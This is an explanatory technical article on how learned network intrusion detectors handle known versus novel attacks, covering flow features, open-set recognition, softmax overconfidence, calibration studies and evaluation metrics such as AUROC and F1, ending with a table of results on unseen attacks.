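# Telling known attacks from novel ones in learned intrusion detectors

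## What a learned intrusion detector has to tell apart

An intrusion detection system is software or a device that monitors a computer network for signs of attack and raises an alarm when it finds them. Security staff investigate the alarm, and some systems also act on their own, for instance by dropping a connection. For a long time engineers wrote the detection rules by hand, but since the 1990s researchers have also used machine learning to derive them from recorded traffic. A learned detector is often very good at spotting the kinds of attack in its recordings. Attackers also use other kinds, however, and most learned detectors cannot report that an attack is of a new kind. They either classify it as harmless or label it as a known kind.

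### What the detector watches

Machines on a network exchange data in packets. Each packet has a header, which holds the sender's and receiver's addresses and other control information, and a payload, which holds the content. A detector that reads whole packets can search the payload for text that indicates an attack. *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection* (Rimmer, Nadeem and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a request to a web server that contains the path of the file where Linux lists its user accounts. This kind of inspection has become less practical because fast networks carry too many packets to read in full, reading them invades the privacy of everyone on the network, and encryption hides much of the content.

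Most learned detectors work on flows. A flow is a summary of one network conversation, meaning all the packets, in both directions, that share the same two addresses, the same two ports (numbers that direct traffic to a particular program on each machine) and the same protocol within some window of time. The summary records the duration, the number of packets and bytes, the packet sizes and the gaps between packets. Each of these numbers is a feature. The summary leaves out the packets' content but still shows a good deal about how the machines behaved. An attempt to overload a server, for example, shows up as many packets in one direction within a short time. Other attacks show up only across many flows. A single failed login is unremarkable, but a thousand in a minute suggest that somebody is guessing passwords. Designers therefore often add features that count recent connections to or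 from the same machine.

Some attacks barely show up in flow data. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a malicious script in a web page, differs from ordinary web traffic in its text but hardly in its size or timing. Yet Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, found a flow-based classifier that caught a surprisingly high share of these attacks. Campos thought the classifier had most likely learned an incidental feature of how the dataset's creators staged the attack. If so, it would probably fail against the same attack elsewhere.

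In an industrial control system (the computers, controllers and networks that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers), the traffic also carries commands to read a sensor, open a valve or run a pump at a given speed. A command may be well formed and come from the right machine but still have a harmful effect on the equipment at that moment, so a detector in a plant may need to watch commands and sensor readings as well as flows.

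### Signatures, anomalies and labelled examples

A signature detector compares traffic with a library of patterns from documented attacks. A match identifies the attack, and false matches are fairly rare. The detector is weak against attacks missing from its library, though it can still catch some of them. *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection* (Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which Snort, a widely used signature detector, caught 17% of 183 attacks for which its rule set had no entry.

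An anomaly detector, by contrast, learns only from benign traffic and flags whatever departs from it. Every attack is new to such a detector, so it treats recorded and unrecorded attacks alike. However, its alarms don't identify the attack and are often false. The method assumes that attacks look unusual and that unusual traffic is malicious, and Rimmer and colleagues find both assumptions doubtful. Scanning, in which an outsider probes a network for open ports, is now so common that it makes up a large part of ordinary background traffic. The researchers judge that an anomaly in a live network is most probably a false alert.

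A supervised detector learns from flows that people have labelled. A training algorithm adjusts the detector to make its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Binary training uses two labels, benign and attack, while multi-class training replaces the attack label with one for each type of attack. The attack type matters because different attacks call for different responses, and staff can't choose a response from a binary alarm alone. As Campos points out, a flow flagged as password guessing could trigger an account lock, and one flagged as part of a flood could trigger a temporary traffic limit.

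Naming an attack is also much harder than detecting one. Campos tested a Random Forest (a vote among many decision trees) on UNSW-NB15, a public dataset with nine types of attack, with no attack campaign's flows in both the training and test data. Balanced accuracy (the share of each class that the detector labels correctly, averaged over the classes) was 99.3% for binary training and 38.2% for multi-class training. Part of the drop is expected, since a random guess is right half the time with two classes and a tenth of the time with ten. But the errors also had a pattern, with many flows from denial-of-service attacks, which overload a machine to make it unavailable, labeled "Exploits". Misnaming is therefore a problem even for attack types in the training data.

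The usual multi-class detector is a closed-set classifier, which must assign every input to one of its training classes, even when none of them fits. Open-set recognition is the task of classifying inputs from the training classes correctly while rejecting all others as unknown.

### Known, novel and out-of-distribution

A known attack, or in-distribution attack, belongs to a type that was labeled in the detector's training data. A novel attack belongs to a type absent from that data. These definitions depend on the attack's type, whereas an input is out-of-distribution when its measured features are unlike the training data.

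Image recognition research has a parallel pair of terms. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) separates semantic shift, the arrival of new classes, from covariate shift, a change in the inputs themselves such as a new visual style. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a vision system that has no category for bicycles and needs to flag one as an unknown concept. If the same system is deployed at night, it encounters familiar categories under unfamiliar conditions and needs to give a different warning. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, add that a classifier may fail to distinguish a new class from the classes it was trained on. A model trained only to separate cars from trucks may confidently label a dog a truck, because its training did not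 require it to learn the features that distinguish dogs. All these mismatches also occur in network traffic.

An attack can be novel by its label but have features similar to those of a known attack. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, trained four binary detectors on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a public dataset of five days of staged traffic, leaving out one family of attacks each time. When that family was distributed denial of service, a flood from many machines at once, all four detectors caught every attack flow. The plausible reason is that the training data still included ordinary denial of service, which produces much the same feature values. Similarly, in *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022), a detector trained without botnet attacks (those run through networks of hijacked computers)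 reached an F1 score of 82% on botnet attacks from other networks. F1 is high only when a detector both catches most attacks and raises few false alarms.

*A novel attack that resembles benign traffic.* When Zaro left password guessing out of training, the Random Forest caught 57% of it, XGBoost (also built from decision trees) caught 4%, and the two neural networks caught 2% and none. Sarhan and colleagues ran a similar test on UNSW-NB15 with "Fuzzers", attacks that send a program random input to find what breaks it. Their neural network caught 20% of the unseen Fuzzers flows and their Random Forest 15%, and both classified the rest as benign. When they repeated the test on the same recorded packets with a different set of flow features, these figures rose to 76% and 51%, while false alarms stayed below 0.2% of benign flows. Whether an attack resembles benign traffic therefore depends on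 the features used, and a designer has some control over those.

A classifier assigns every flow to one side of its boundary, even a flow far from all its training data, so the Fuzzers flows may have been missed without being near copies of benign ones. Sarhan and colleagues measured how far the features of the test data, including the left-out attack, had moved from those of the training data. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another. Most attack types gave a distance of about 0.2 and Fuzzers about 0.5, which is consistent with its poor detection. But the type labelled "Generic" gave about 1.0, the largest of all, and the neural network detected 96% of it. Distance from the training data therefore does not by itself determine whether the detector will catch an attack.

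*A known attack can look out-of-distribution.* Campos trained detectors on CIC-IDS2017 and ran them on CIC-IDS2018, a successor with largely the same attack tools on a different network. The binary XGBoost detector caught 23.5% of the attacks. In *NetAgent* (2026), existing detectors that scored about 98% on UNSW-NB15 fell to an F1 of about 3% at best on the attack categories that UNSW-NB15 shares with CIC-IDS2017. Poor transfer is only indirect evidence that the inputs changed, since two datasets may also use the same label for different things.

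In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) trained small detectors on one industrial dataset and ran them on two others. The detectors relied chiefly on the broad range into which a port number fell. Attacks on the two new networks mostly lacked the most influential range, which was 96 times as common in the training network's attack traffic as in one new network's, and 435 times as common as in the other's.

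Harmless traffic can look out-of-distribution. When a water works installs new cameras, or a contractor plugs in a laptop to service a pump, the resulting flows can be unlike anything in the training data. A change of network has the same effect on a large scale. In *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a detector moved from the 2018 CIC traffic to the 2017 traffic raised false alarms on 19% of benign flows.

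An out-of-distribution flag is thus only evidence of novelty. The operator still has to determine whether the flagged flow is an attack and, if so, whether it is a new type or a known type in a new setting. Methods for producing these flags came mostly from image recognition, and Corsini and Yang (2023) tried six of them on network traffic in *Are Existing Out-Of-Distribution Techniques Suitable for Network Intrusion Detection?*

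Whether an attack counts as novel also depends on how researchers divide attacks into types. Campos merged five denial-of-service tools into one class, so a tool missing from the training data still counted as a known attack. Zaro treated denial of service and distributed denial of service as separate families, so leaving one out of the training data made it novel. Either choice is defensible, but a study that divides attacks finely will contain more novel attacks that are easy to catch, because similar attacks remain in the training data, and this will raise its average.

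### Three true states and three verdicts

A flow is benign, part of a known attack, or part of a novel one, and an ideal detector has a verdict for each case. *MI²DAS* (2026), a design for industrial networks, uses one stage to separate normal traffic from abnormal and another to sort the abnormal traffic into known attack types and an unknown pool. The table shows the possible verdicts for each true state and the consequence of each error.

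| True state | Verdict: benign | Verdict: a named attack | Verdict: unknown attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Correct | False alarm with a misleading name. An automatic response may lock out a legitimate user or block traffic that the plant needs. | False alarm without a name. Staff investigate from scratch and find nothing. |
| Known attack | Missed attack, although a prepared response existed. | Correct if the name is right. A wrong name leads to the wrong response. | Caught, but staff lose time working out what others have already documented. |
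| Novel attack | Missed attack. Nobody investigates, and nobody collects a sample for later training. | Alarm under a false name. Staff respond to a different attack and may close the case too early. | Correct. Staff know that no prepared response applies. |

A binary detector merges the two columns on the right because it raises only one kind of alarm. A closed-set multi-class detector has no "unknown attack" column, so any verdict it gives on a novel attack is wrong.

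A detector can get a novel attack wrong in two ways. It may raise no alarm, because the attack falls on the benign side of its boundary, or it may raise an alarm under the wrong name, because the attack falls on the attack side and is nearest to some known type. Making the detector more sensitive turns some missed attacks into alarms, but it also causes more false alarms on benign traffic and does not correct the names. Adding an "unknown" verdict corrects the names, but it helps with missed attacks only if the detector also checks for novelty among the flows it would otherwise pass as benign. *MI²DAS* checks for unknown attacks only in abnormal traffic, so a novel attack that its first stage passes as normal never reaches that check.

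When a detector raises an alarm but misnames the attack, the harm depends on what the operator does with the name, so it cannot be measured from a dataset. Calling a distributed flood ordinary denial of service may do little harm, because limiting the traffic is a sensible response to both. But if an intruder quietly maps a plant's controllers in a way that no training set contains, and the detector calls it a port scan, an analyst with a full queue could reasonably leave the alarm until last, because port scans are so common. The harm is worse where the name triggers an automatic response. For example, a false verdict of password guessing could lock an operator out of a control screen during an attack.

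Published results often do not separate the two errors. Sarhan and colleagues define a "zero-day detection rate" as the share of flows from the left-out attack type that the detector calls malicious. Zaro built a multi-class detector with a simple check for unknowns, and counted a flow as detected if the top-scoring class was an attack, or if it was benign with low confidence. Both are fair measures of whether the detector raises an alarm, but neither gives the share of novel attacks that it recognised as new.

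### What "zero-day" refers to

Much of this research is described as work on zero-day attacks. The online glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *zero day attack* as "an attack that exploits a previously unknown hardware, firmware, or software vulnerability". A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the system should forbid, and "zero days" is how long defenders have had to fix it. This settled meaning differs from "an attack of a type absent from the training data", and it does not specify how the attack behaves on the network.

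Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju (2026), in *Zero Day Attacks*, examined 42 real zero-day incidents from the past four years, drawn from public sources, and concluded that the novelty lay in the vulnerability rather than in what the attackers did with it. They combined these incidents with two larger catalogues, one of 380 records from Google's Project Zero, covering 2014 to 2025, and one of 892 from a Czech database that goes back to 2006. After removing overlaps, they had 937 separate vulnerabilities. About 71% were memory-corruption flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch.

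Their main example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a very widely used logging component. Text supplied by an attacker could make the component fetch and run code from a remote machine. Running code on someone else's computer is one of attackers' oldest aims, but doing it through a logging tool was new. The flaw had existed for more than eight years before its disclosure.

The finding is useful but less surprising than it sounds. The larger catalogues list exploited vulnerabilities, and the official definition requires an unknown vulnerability, so every case was almost certain to involve one. The more substantive claim is that the behaviour was familiar, but Jibunoh and colleagues based it on their reading of 42 incident descriptions and did not measure network traffic. An attack whose aim looks familiar to an analyst may still produce flows unlike any in a detector's training data, and flows that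 look familiar may come from a new kind of attack. They also remark that no learned detector was reported to have found the Log4Shell flaw in the eight years before its disclosure. This is weak evidence against the detectors, because a flaw that nobody is exploiting generates no traffic to detect.

The distinction between a novel vulnerability and a novel behaviour matters when reading claims of "zero-day detection". Researchers usually support such a claim by leaving an attack type out of training and then testing on it. This tests detection of novel behaviour, but it does not show that the detector would notice an unknown flaw being exploited at the moment of break-in. Some exploits are very hard to notice at that point. Jibunoh and colleagues list several that can look statistically normal, including Heartbleed, a flaw that let outsiders read fragments of a server's memory.

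The mismatch can also help the defender. Suppose an intruder enters through an unknown flaw in a remote-access gateway, then scans the network and guesses passwords. The break-in is a zero-day attack, but the scanning and guessing are known attacks, which an ordinary closed-set detector may catch and name correctly. A zero-day attack can therefore belong in either the known or the novel row of the table. A new technique used against a published, unpatched flaw is a novel attack but not a zero-day attack.

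Some researchers stretch the term further by altering the features of known attacks to create "new" ones, and treat resistance to these as a sign of readiness for zero-day attacks. Zaro tested this assumption. The four detectors caught between 91% and 99.7% of flows from known attacks altered within limits that a real attacker might plausibly manage, but averaged between 23% and 76% on attack families left out of training.

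Unknown vulnerabilities are becoming easier to find. Jibunoh and colleagues cite Anthropic's Mythos model, which has found thousands in operating systems, browsers and other widely used software, including one that was 27 years old. If attackers gain comparable tools, more intrusions will start from a flaw that no signature covers. Intruders may still behave in familiar ways once they are inside, which is a reason to keep improving the detection of known attacks too.

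### Counting the errors

An invented example is enough to define the measures. A detector that can give all three verdicts processes 1,150 flows, of which 1,000 are benign, 100 come from known attacks and 50 come from one type of attack left out of training.

| True state | Benign | Named attack | Unknown attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 980 | 15 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Known attack | 4 | 93 | 3 | 100 |
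| Novel attack | 20 | 18 | 12 | 50 |

The false-positive rate is the share of benign flows that raise an alarm, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. In a real network, where attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even at that rate.

The detection rate is the share of attack flows that raise any alarm, regardless of the alarm's label. It is 96 out of 100 for known attacks and 30 out of 50 (18 plus 12), or 60%, for the novel attack. The combined rate is 126 out of 150, or 84%, which makes the weak result on the novel attack hard to see.

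The recognition rate is the share of novel-attack flows that the detector labels unknown, here 12 out of 50, or 24%. It can never exceed the detection rate for the same flows, and the difference between the two is the share mislabeled as known attacks, here 36%. The remaining 40% raised no alarm. A detector that labeled everything unknown would have a recognition rate of 100%, so the rate needs to be reported with the false-positive rate and the share of known attacks labeled unknown, which is 3 out of 100 in this example.

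All these figures depend on a threshold. Behind each verdict is a score, such as the detector's estimate of how suspicious a flow is, and an alarm sounds when the score passes a set level. AUROC is a way of judging the score without choosing a level. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack flow scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one:

AUROC = P(score of attack flow > score of benign flow)

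An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. In the example, suppose the 30 novel flows that raised an alarm score higher than all 1,000 benign flows, and the 20 missed ones each score higher than exactly 900 of them. The AUROC is then (30 × 1,000 + 20 × 900) / (50 × 1,000) = 0.96.

That AUROC looks excellent, although the detector missed two novel flows in five. A detector could even have an AUROC of 0.90 and catch no novel flows at a false-positive rate of 2%. This would happen if all 50 novel flows outscored 900 benign flows and fell below the other 100, because the alarm threshold would sit among the 20 highest-scoring benign flows. Zaro found this problem in practice with port scans left out of training, where XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.949 but caught only 10% of the flows when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of benign traffic. An anomaly detector in the same tests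 had an AUROC of 0.886 on password guessing and caught none of it.

The meaning of an AUROC also depends on which two groups it compares. Comparing novel attacks with benign traffic tests whether the detector can raise an alarm, while comparing them with known attacks tests whether it can label the alarm correctly. A detector may do well on one comparison and badly on the other.

The F1 score needs the same care. It combines the detection rate with precision, the share of alarms that are real:

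F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

In the example, 126 of the 146 alarms are real, so precision is 86% and F1 is 0.85. Some studies compute F1 over all classes together, so benign traffic dominates the result. In *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection*, every detector tested on unseen attack families reached an F1 above 0.998 but caught none of the attacks.

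## Why a multi-class classifier gives novel attacks a known name

A closed-set classifier labels every flow with one of its training classes because its final calculation can't produce any other result. Training doesn't change this, since every flow in the training data belongs to one of those classes.

### From features to a name

A neural network classifier passes a flow's features through several layers of simple calculations to produce an embedding, the list of numbers that represents the flow just before classification. Each training class has its own weights. The network multiplies each number in the embedding by the class's corresponding weight and adds up the results to get that class's logit, or raw score. In the network that Corsini and Yang built for their tests, 20 features pass through layers of 128, 64, 32 and finally 2 units. The resulting two-number embedding yields four logits,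 one for benign traffic and one for each of three attacks.

The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities. For K classes with logits z(1) to z(K), the probability of class k is

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(K))]

where exp(z) is the number 2.718… raised to the power z. The verdict is the class with the largest probability. Since exp(z) is always positive, the probabilities add up to one whatever the logits are, and with three classes at least one of them must be a third or more. No set of logits gives every class a low probability.

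Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the training flows. For a flow whose correct class is y, the loss is

loss = −log p(y) = log[1 + sum over the other classes j of exp(z(j) − z(y))]

The loss is close to zero when the correct class has a probability near 100%, and about 4.6 when that probability is 1%. Substituting the softmax formula into the first form gives the second, which contains only differences between logits. The loss therefore falls as the correct logit pulls ahead of the others, and no term in it measures whether the flow resembles any of the classes. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, treats detecting unfamiliar inputs as a separate yes-or-no task, in which inputs from the training distribution are labeled 0 and inputs from outside it are labeled 1. An ordinary classifier is trained only on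 inputs that would be labeled 0.

An invented example shows the consequence. A detector has three classes, and two flows reach it.

| Flow | Logits (denial of service, password guessing, benign) | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Known denial-of-service flow | 9, 2, 1 | 99.88%, 0.09%, 0.03% |
| Novel attack | 1, −6, −7 | 99.88%, 0.09%, 0.03% |

Every logit of the novel flow is 8 lower, so it matches all three classes much less well. But softmax depends only on the gaps between the logits, which are 7 and 8 in both rows, so the detector calls both flows denial of service with 99.9% confidence. That figure is the probability that a flow is denial of service, assuming it belongs to one of the three classes, and the novel flow belongs to none of them.

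Answering "unknown" whenever the largest probability is below, say, 90% would not solve the problem. It would let both flows through, and it would also reject some known attacks, because a low maximum usually means that the classifier has split the probability between two familiar names. The denial-of-service flows that Campos's detector labelled "Exploits" are a likely example, since they were hard to name but not new. Boult and colleagues write in *Learning and the Unknown* (2019) that "uncertain is not unknown", and Li and colleagues call treating the two as the same a confusion of label uncertainty with novelty.

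### Regions that extend past the data

Each flow can be pictured as a point whose coordinates are its features. Every point has some largest class probability, so the classifier divides the entire space among its classes, including the parts where it has no training data. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gave the problem its first formal definition. It uses "open space" for the space far from known data, where a classifier has no good basis for a label. The paper studied the linear support vector machine, which separates a class from the others with a flat boundary and gives the class's name to everything on one side, however far it lies from any example.

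Their measure of the problem for a given class is the open space risk:

open space risk = (volume of open space that gets the class's name) / (volume of all space that gets the class's name)

Suppose that the training data fit inside a ball of radius r, that possible inputs fill a larger ball of radius R around the same centre, and that the classifier assigns half of the larger ball to the class. The open space risk is about 1 − (r/R)^d, where d is the number of features. If R is twice r, the risk is 75% with two features and above 99.9999% with 20. This shows how little of the space the training error covers, but it is not the probability of an error, because the risk is a ratio of volumes and attacks do not fall at random points. Scheirer and colleagues propose minimising open space risk and training error together, whereas ordinary training minimises only the error.

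Labelling more attack types does not remove the open space, because a new class takes its region from its neighbours and the regions together still cover everything. Scheirer and colleagues point out that a single additional training example can make things worse. The boundary moves to keep the widest possible gap between the known examples, and a small tilt near the data shifts it a long way far from the data.

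A neural network can also grow more confident as an input moves away from the training data. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that such a network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided pieces, and that within each piece every logit is a straight-line function of the features. If all the features of almost any flow are multiplied by an ever larger factor, the flow eventually enters a piece that it never leaves, and each logit then changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes have exactly the same weights in that piece, one logit pulls steadily ahead and the probability of its class approaches 100%. With two classes, a gap of 1 between the logits gives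 a probability of 73%, and a gap of 7 gives 99.9%. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to soften overconfident probabilities, only delays the rise.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. Byte counts and durations can, but pixel brightness has a maximum, so the result applies more directly to flows than to images. It does not establish how far out the confidence becomes high, or that real attacks reach that distance. Corsini and Yang feed their network the logarithms of the continuous features, which brings extreme values much closer to ordinary ones. Hein and colleagues also prove that a radial basis function network, whose units are active only near stored training examples, avoids high confidence far from the data by giving all classes nearly equal probabilities.

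Decision trees have the same gap for a different reason. A tree compares one feature at a time with a fixed threshold and sends the flow left or right, so every flow ends at some leaf, which holds a class or a score. If the highest threshold on packet count in a tree is 5,000, a flow of 6,000 packets and one of 60 million take the same branch wherever the tree tests that feature. A Random Forest averages the leaf results, and a multi-class XGBoost detector adds up leaf scores to get logits and then applies softmax. Once a flow's feature values are past the outermost thresholds, making them more extreme leaves the confidence of both detectors unchanged, whereas a ReLU network's confidence can keep rising.

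### Features the classifier did not need

The classifier maps many novel attacks onto a known class, rather than into open space, because it has not kept the features that would set them apart. Once a few features separate the training classes, the loss is already low, and another feature that does not distinguish between those classes can do little to reduce it.

Li and colleagues demonstrated this by training an image network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then testing it on dogs. The dogs' embeddings overlapped heavily with the cats', and a novelty score based on distance from the known classes reached an AUROC of 0.537, hardly better than chance. To find out whether a better score would have helped, they took embeddings from four networks trained on 1,000 classes and trained a simple linear classifier to separate known images from new ones. The classifier had labels for both groups,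 which no real detector has, but it still could not fully separate them on the harder datasets. A more flexible classifier might have done somewhat better, but no score computed from an embedding can recover information the embedding has lost.

Information that would help identify novel attacks can be lost before training. Corsini and Yang started with more than 80 flow features and kept 20, chosen largely by how much they helped a Random Forest classify labelled traffic. Their network then compressed the 20 into two numbers, and its F1 score on the four known classes remained above 99%. They checked that this compression did not hurt classification, but a test on known classes cannot show what information about unknown ones was lost. For instance, a detector that learns to separate floods and password guessing from benign traffic by packet rate may ignore the ratio of outgoing to incoming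 bytes, which could be the best clue to a slow theft of data.

Industrial traffic has the same difficulty. In *Known Meets Unknown*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested a novelty signal on three industrial control datasets, treating half the classes in each as unknown. The signal was how much a trained network's output changed when they added random noise to its weights. Used alone, it was 99.65% accurate on one dataset but only about 72% and 73% accurate on the other two. Zhao and colleagues expect such failures where unknown inputs closely resemble a known class. One rival method recognised only 16% of the unknown flows in the gas-pipeline data.

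### Why the name is often "benign"

Benign traffic is usually the most varied class. It includes web browsing, backups, video calls and clock synchronization, so it covers a wide region of the feature space. The attacks in a training set often come from a few tools that produce loud, repetitive traffic. A classifier can do well by learning the patterns of those tools and labeling everything else benign. A quiet new attack then has a good chance of being labeled benign too.

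The class proportions in the training data also favour a known label. A classifier trained with cross-entropy estimates the probability of each class given the features, and that estimate depends partly on how common the class was in training. If a flow's features fit every class equally badly, the estimate matches those proportions, so with 95% benign training data the best estimate is a 95% chance that the flow is benign. Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026) describe this bias towards the majority class in *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection*. Their dataset has about 1.8 million flows, including over a million benign ones and only 11 in the smallest attack class.

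Designers can counter the base rates by drawing training flows equally from each class, as Corsini and Yang did, but this does not address novel attacks that resemble benign traffic. Wilkie and colleagues also balanced their training batches, yet an ordinary network still scored Heartbleed flows as less suspicious than almost all benign ones, with an AUROC of 0.07. The same network reached 0.996 on SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form, though it had not seen that attack in training either.

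### Accuracy and calibration on known data

Accuracy on the known classes measures how well the detector chooses among its names, so it is unaffected by how the detector handles flows that none of those names fit. Calibration looks like a more promising remedy because it concerns confidence directly. A detector is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the flows it names with 80% confidence should be named correctly.

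In *When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks*, Alalawi (2026) tested whether calibration lasts when new attack types appear, using logistic regression (a simple linear classifier), a Random Forest and XGBoost on two public datasets. NSL-KDD, a cleaned version of a dataset from 1999, has 125,973 training records and 22,544 test records. Its five classes are normal traffic, denial of service, probing, remote-to-local attacks (an outsider gains access to a machine) and user-to-root attacks (an ordinary user gains administrator rights). The test file includes 17 attack types missing from the training file, but each belongs to one of the four attack classes. The other dataset, UNSW-NB15, has the same nine attack families in its training and test files.

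Alalawi trained each classifier on 60% of the training file and tested it on a held-back fifth of that file and on the official test file. The measure was expected calibration error, which is the gap between average confidence and the share of correct names, averaged over 15 equal groups of predictions sorted by confidence. An error of 0.2 means that confidence is off by 20 percentage points on average. The last two columns below show attempts to reduce the error.

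| Dataset and classifier | Held-back training data | Official test file | Test file, after temperature scaling fitted on training-file data | Test file, after isotonic regression fitted on labelled test-file data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD, logistic regression | 0.007 | 0.209 | 0.211 | 0.058 |
| NSL-KDD, Random Forest | 0.006 | 0.170 | 0.205 | 0.064 |
| NSL-KDD, XGBoost | 0.000 | 0.206 | 0.208 | 0.042 |
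| UNSW-NB15, logistic regression | 0.012 | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.013 |
| UNSW-NB15, Random Forest | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| UNSW-NB15, XGBoost | 0.011 | 0.043 | 0.053 | 0.009 |

All three classifiers were well calibrated on familiar data. Their calibration error rose to around 0.2 on the NSL-KDD test file, which contains new attack types, but stayed below 0.07 on UNSW-NB15. The amount of change in the features does not seem to explain this difference, because both test files differed noticeably from their training data. Alalawi trained a separate classifier to distinguish training records from test records, and it reached an AUROC of 0.87 on NSL-KDD and 0.81 on UNSW-NB15.

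For XGBoost on NSL-KDD, the error was concentrated in the normal class (0.203) and the remote-to-local class (0.116). The detector correctly labelled 97% of normal records but only 8% of remote-to-local attacks, and it confidently labelled many attacks as normal. The new attack types each belonged to a class in the training data, so the detector could still have labelled them correctly, which would be impossible for an attack from outside all the classes.

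The two datasets differ in other ways, so Alalawi also ran a controlled test on UNSW-NB15, removing one attack family at a time from the training data of a binary XGBoost detector. For six of the seven families tested, the detector still flagged at least 98% of the removed family's flows. For Fuzzers, which also gave Sarhan and colleagues trouble, detection fell from 90% to 40%, and the detector's average confidence that a Fuzzers flow was benign was 59%. Fuzzers was also the hardest family to separate from benign traffic by its features, with an AUROC of 0.942 against 0.998 or more for the others. Alalawi treats this as an association and does not claim to have shown the mechanism. Because the detector was binary, the test does not show what name a multi-class detector would have given these flows.

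Recalibration adjusts a detector's probabilities after training, using labelled examples. Alalawi tried temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant, Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to each class's score, and isotonic regression, which fits a rising staircase to it. Fitting them on data from the training file did not reliably help, and temperature scaling made the Random Forest on NSL-KDD worse. The earlier example shows why, since its two flows have identical probabilities and any correction computed from those probabilities treats both flows the same. On known data, a confidence of 99.9% is also usually justified.

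Fitting the calibrator on a labelled quarter of the test file worked much better. Isotonic regression gave the lowest error in five of the six combinations, and Platt scaling was slightly better for the Random Forest on NSL-KDD. For XGBoost on that dataset, isotonic regression also raised the share of remote-to-local attacks named correctly from 8% to 55% and of probing from 64% to 77%, while the share for normal traffic fell from 97% to 95%. It lowered the inflated probability of the normal class, so the classifier chose attack names more often. A sample of 100 labelled records was enough to cut the calibration error from 0.206 to 0.047.

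This remedy depends on someone having already found and labelled attacks from the new environment. Each sample of 100 contained between four and eight of the 17 new types and no user-to-root attacks, so the good average is weak evidence about the rare classes. After recalibration on a sample that included Fuzzers, the hardest family, the detector caught 34% of them, slightly fewer than before.

Alalawi also estimated the operating cost on NSL-KDD, counting a missed attack as ten false alarms. For XGBoost, the cost per record was 1.65 with the uncalibrated probabilities at the threshold that the cost ratio implies, and 0.13 after recalibration. Keeping the uncalibrated probabilities and choosing a better threshold from the same labelled sample also gave 0.13. For the Random Forest, choosing a better threshold alone gave a lower cost than recalibration. Most of the reduction came from where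 the threshold was set, but moving a single alarm threshold does not correct the attack names that the classifier assigns.

### When a good classifier does rank novel attacks lower

There is good evidence that an ordinary classifier often contains more information about novelty than its predicted labels show. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers on some of a dataset's classes and used the rest as unknowns. The classifiers that were most accurate on the known classes were also best at ranking unknown images below known ones. Across the standard benchmarks, the correlation between accuracy and this ranking ability, measured by AUROC, was 0.95. On a much larger set of images, with many network designs, it was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. On the hardest standard benchmark, better training raised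 one network's accuracy from 64% to 84% and its AUROC from 0.70 to 0.83.

Vaze and colleagues explain the link through the size of the values in the embedding. Larger values generally produce larger logits, which lower the loss on correctly classified examples, so training enlarges the embeddings of easy examples. It keeps the embeddings of ambiguous examples small, because large ones risk a large loss. Images from unknown classes also tended to have small embeddings and low logits. Softmax removes much of this information about size, so Vaze and colleagues recommend using the largest logit as the score. In the worked example, the largest logits are 9 and 1, and any cutoff between them separates the two flows that softmax scores alike.

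They also argue from theory that a more accurate classifier should be better calibrated, because cross-entropy training with unlimited data produces perfect calibration. Its low confidence should then be a better sign of an unknown class. Alalawi's results count against extending this to new attacks, because XGBoost's calibration error rose from almost zero to 0.206 when new types appeared. The argument from embedding size does not depend on calibration, so these results do not weaken it.

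It is less clear how far the link applies to network traffic, where detectors commonly score above 99% on known classes. Vaze and colleagues say that the trend they found is harder to see at very high accuracy. Wilkie and colleagues compared six methods with known-class accuracies between 99.5% and 99.8%, and their AUROC for separating unknown attacks from known traffic ranged from 0.57 to 0.97. Accuracy did not predict which of these methods did well. However, the only unknown attacks were Heartbleed and SQL injection, and the methods differed in more than accuracy.

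Corsini and Yang tested this more directly, using the simplest score, the largest softmax probability. They trained the same network on three mixtures of attacks and set the cutoff so that 5% of known traffic fell below it. Known-class F1 was above 99% each time. The table shows how much of each unseen attack fell below the cutoff under ordinary training.

| Attack | Trained on FTP password guessing and two floods | Trained on SSH password guessing and two floods | Trained on botnet traffic and two floods |
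|---|---|---|---|
| FTP password guessing | In training | 100% | 0% |
| SSH password guessing | 50% | In training | 0% |
| HTTP denial of service | 9% | 100% | 0% |
| Botnet | 0% | 0% | In training |
| Web attacks | 33% | 10% | 29% |

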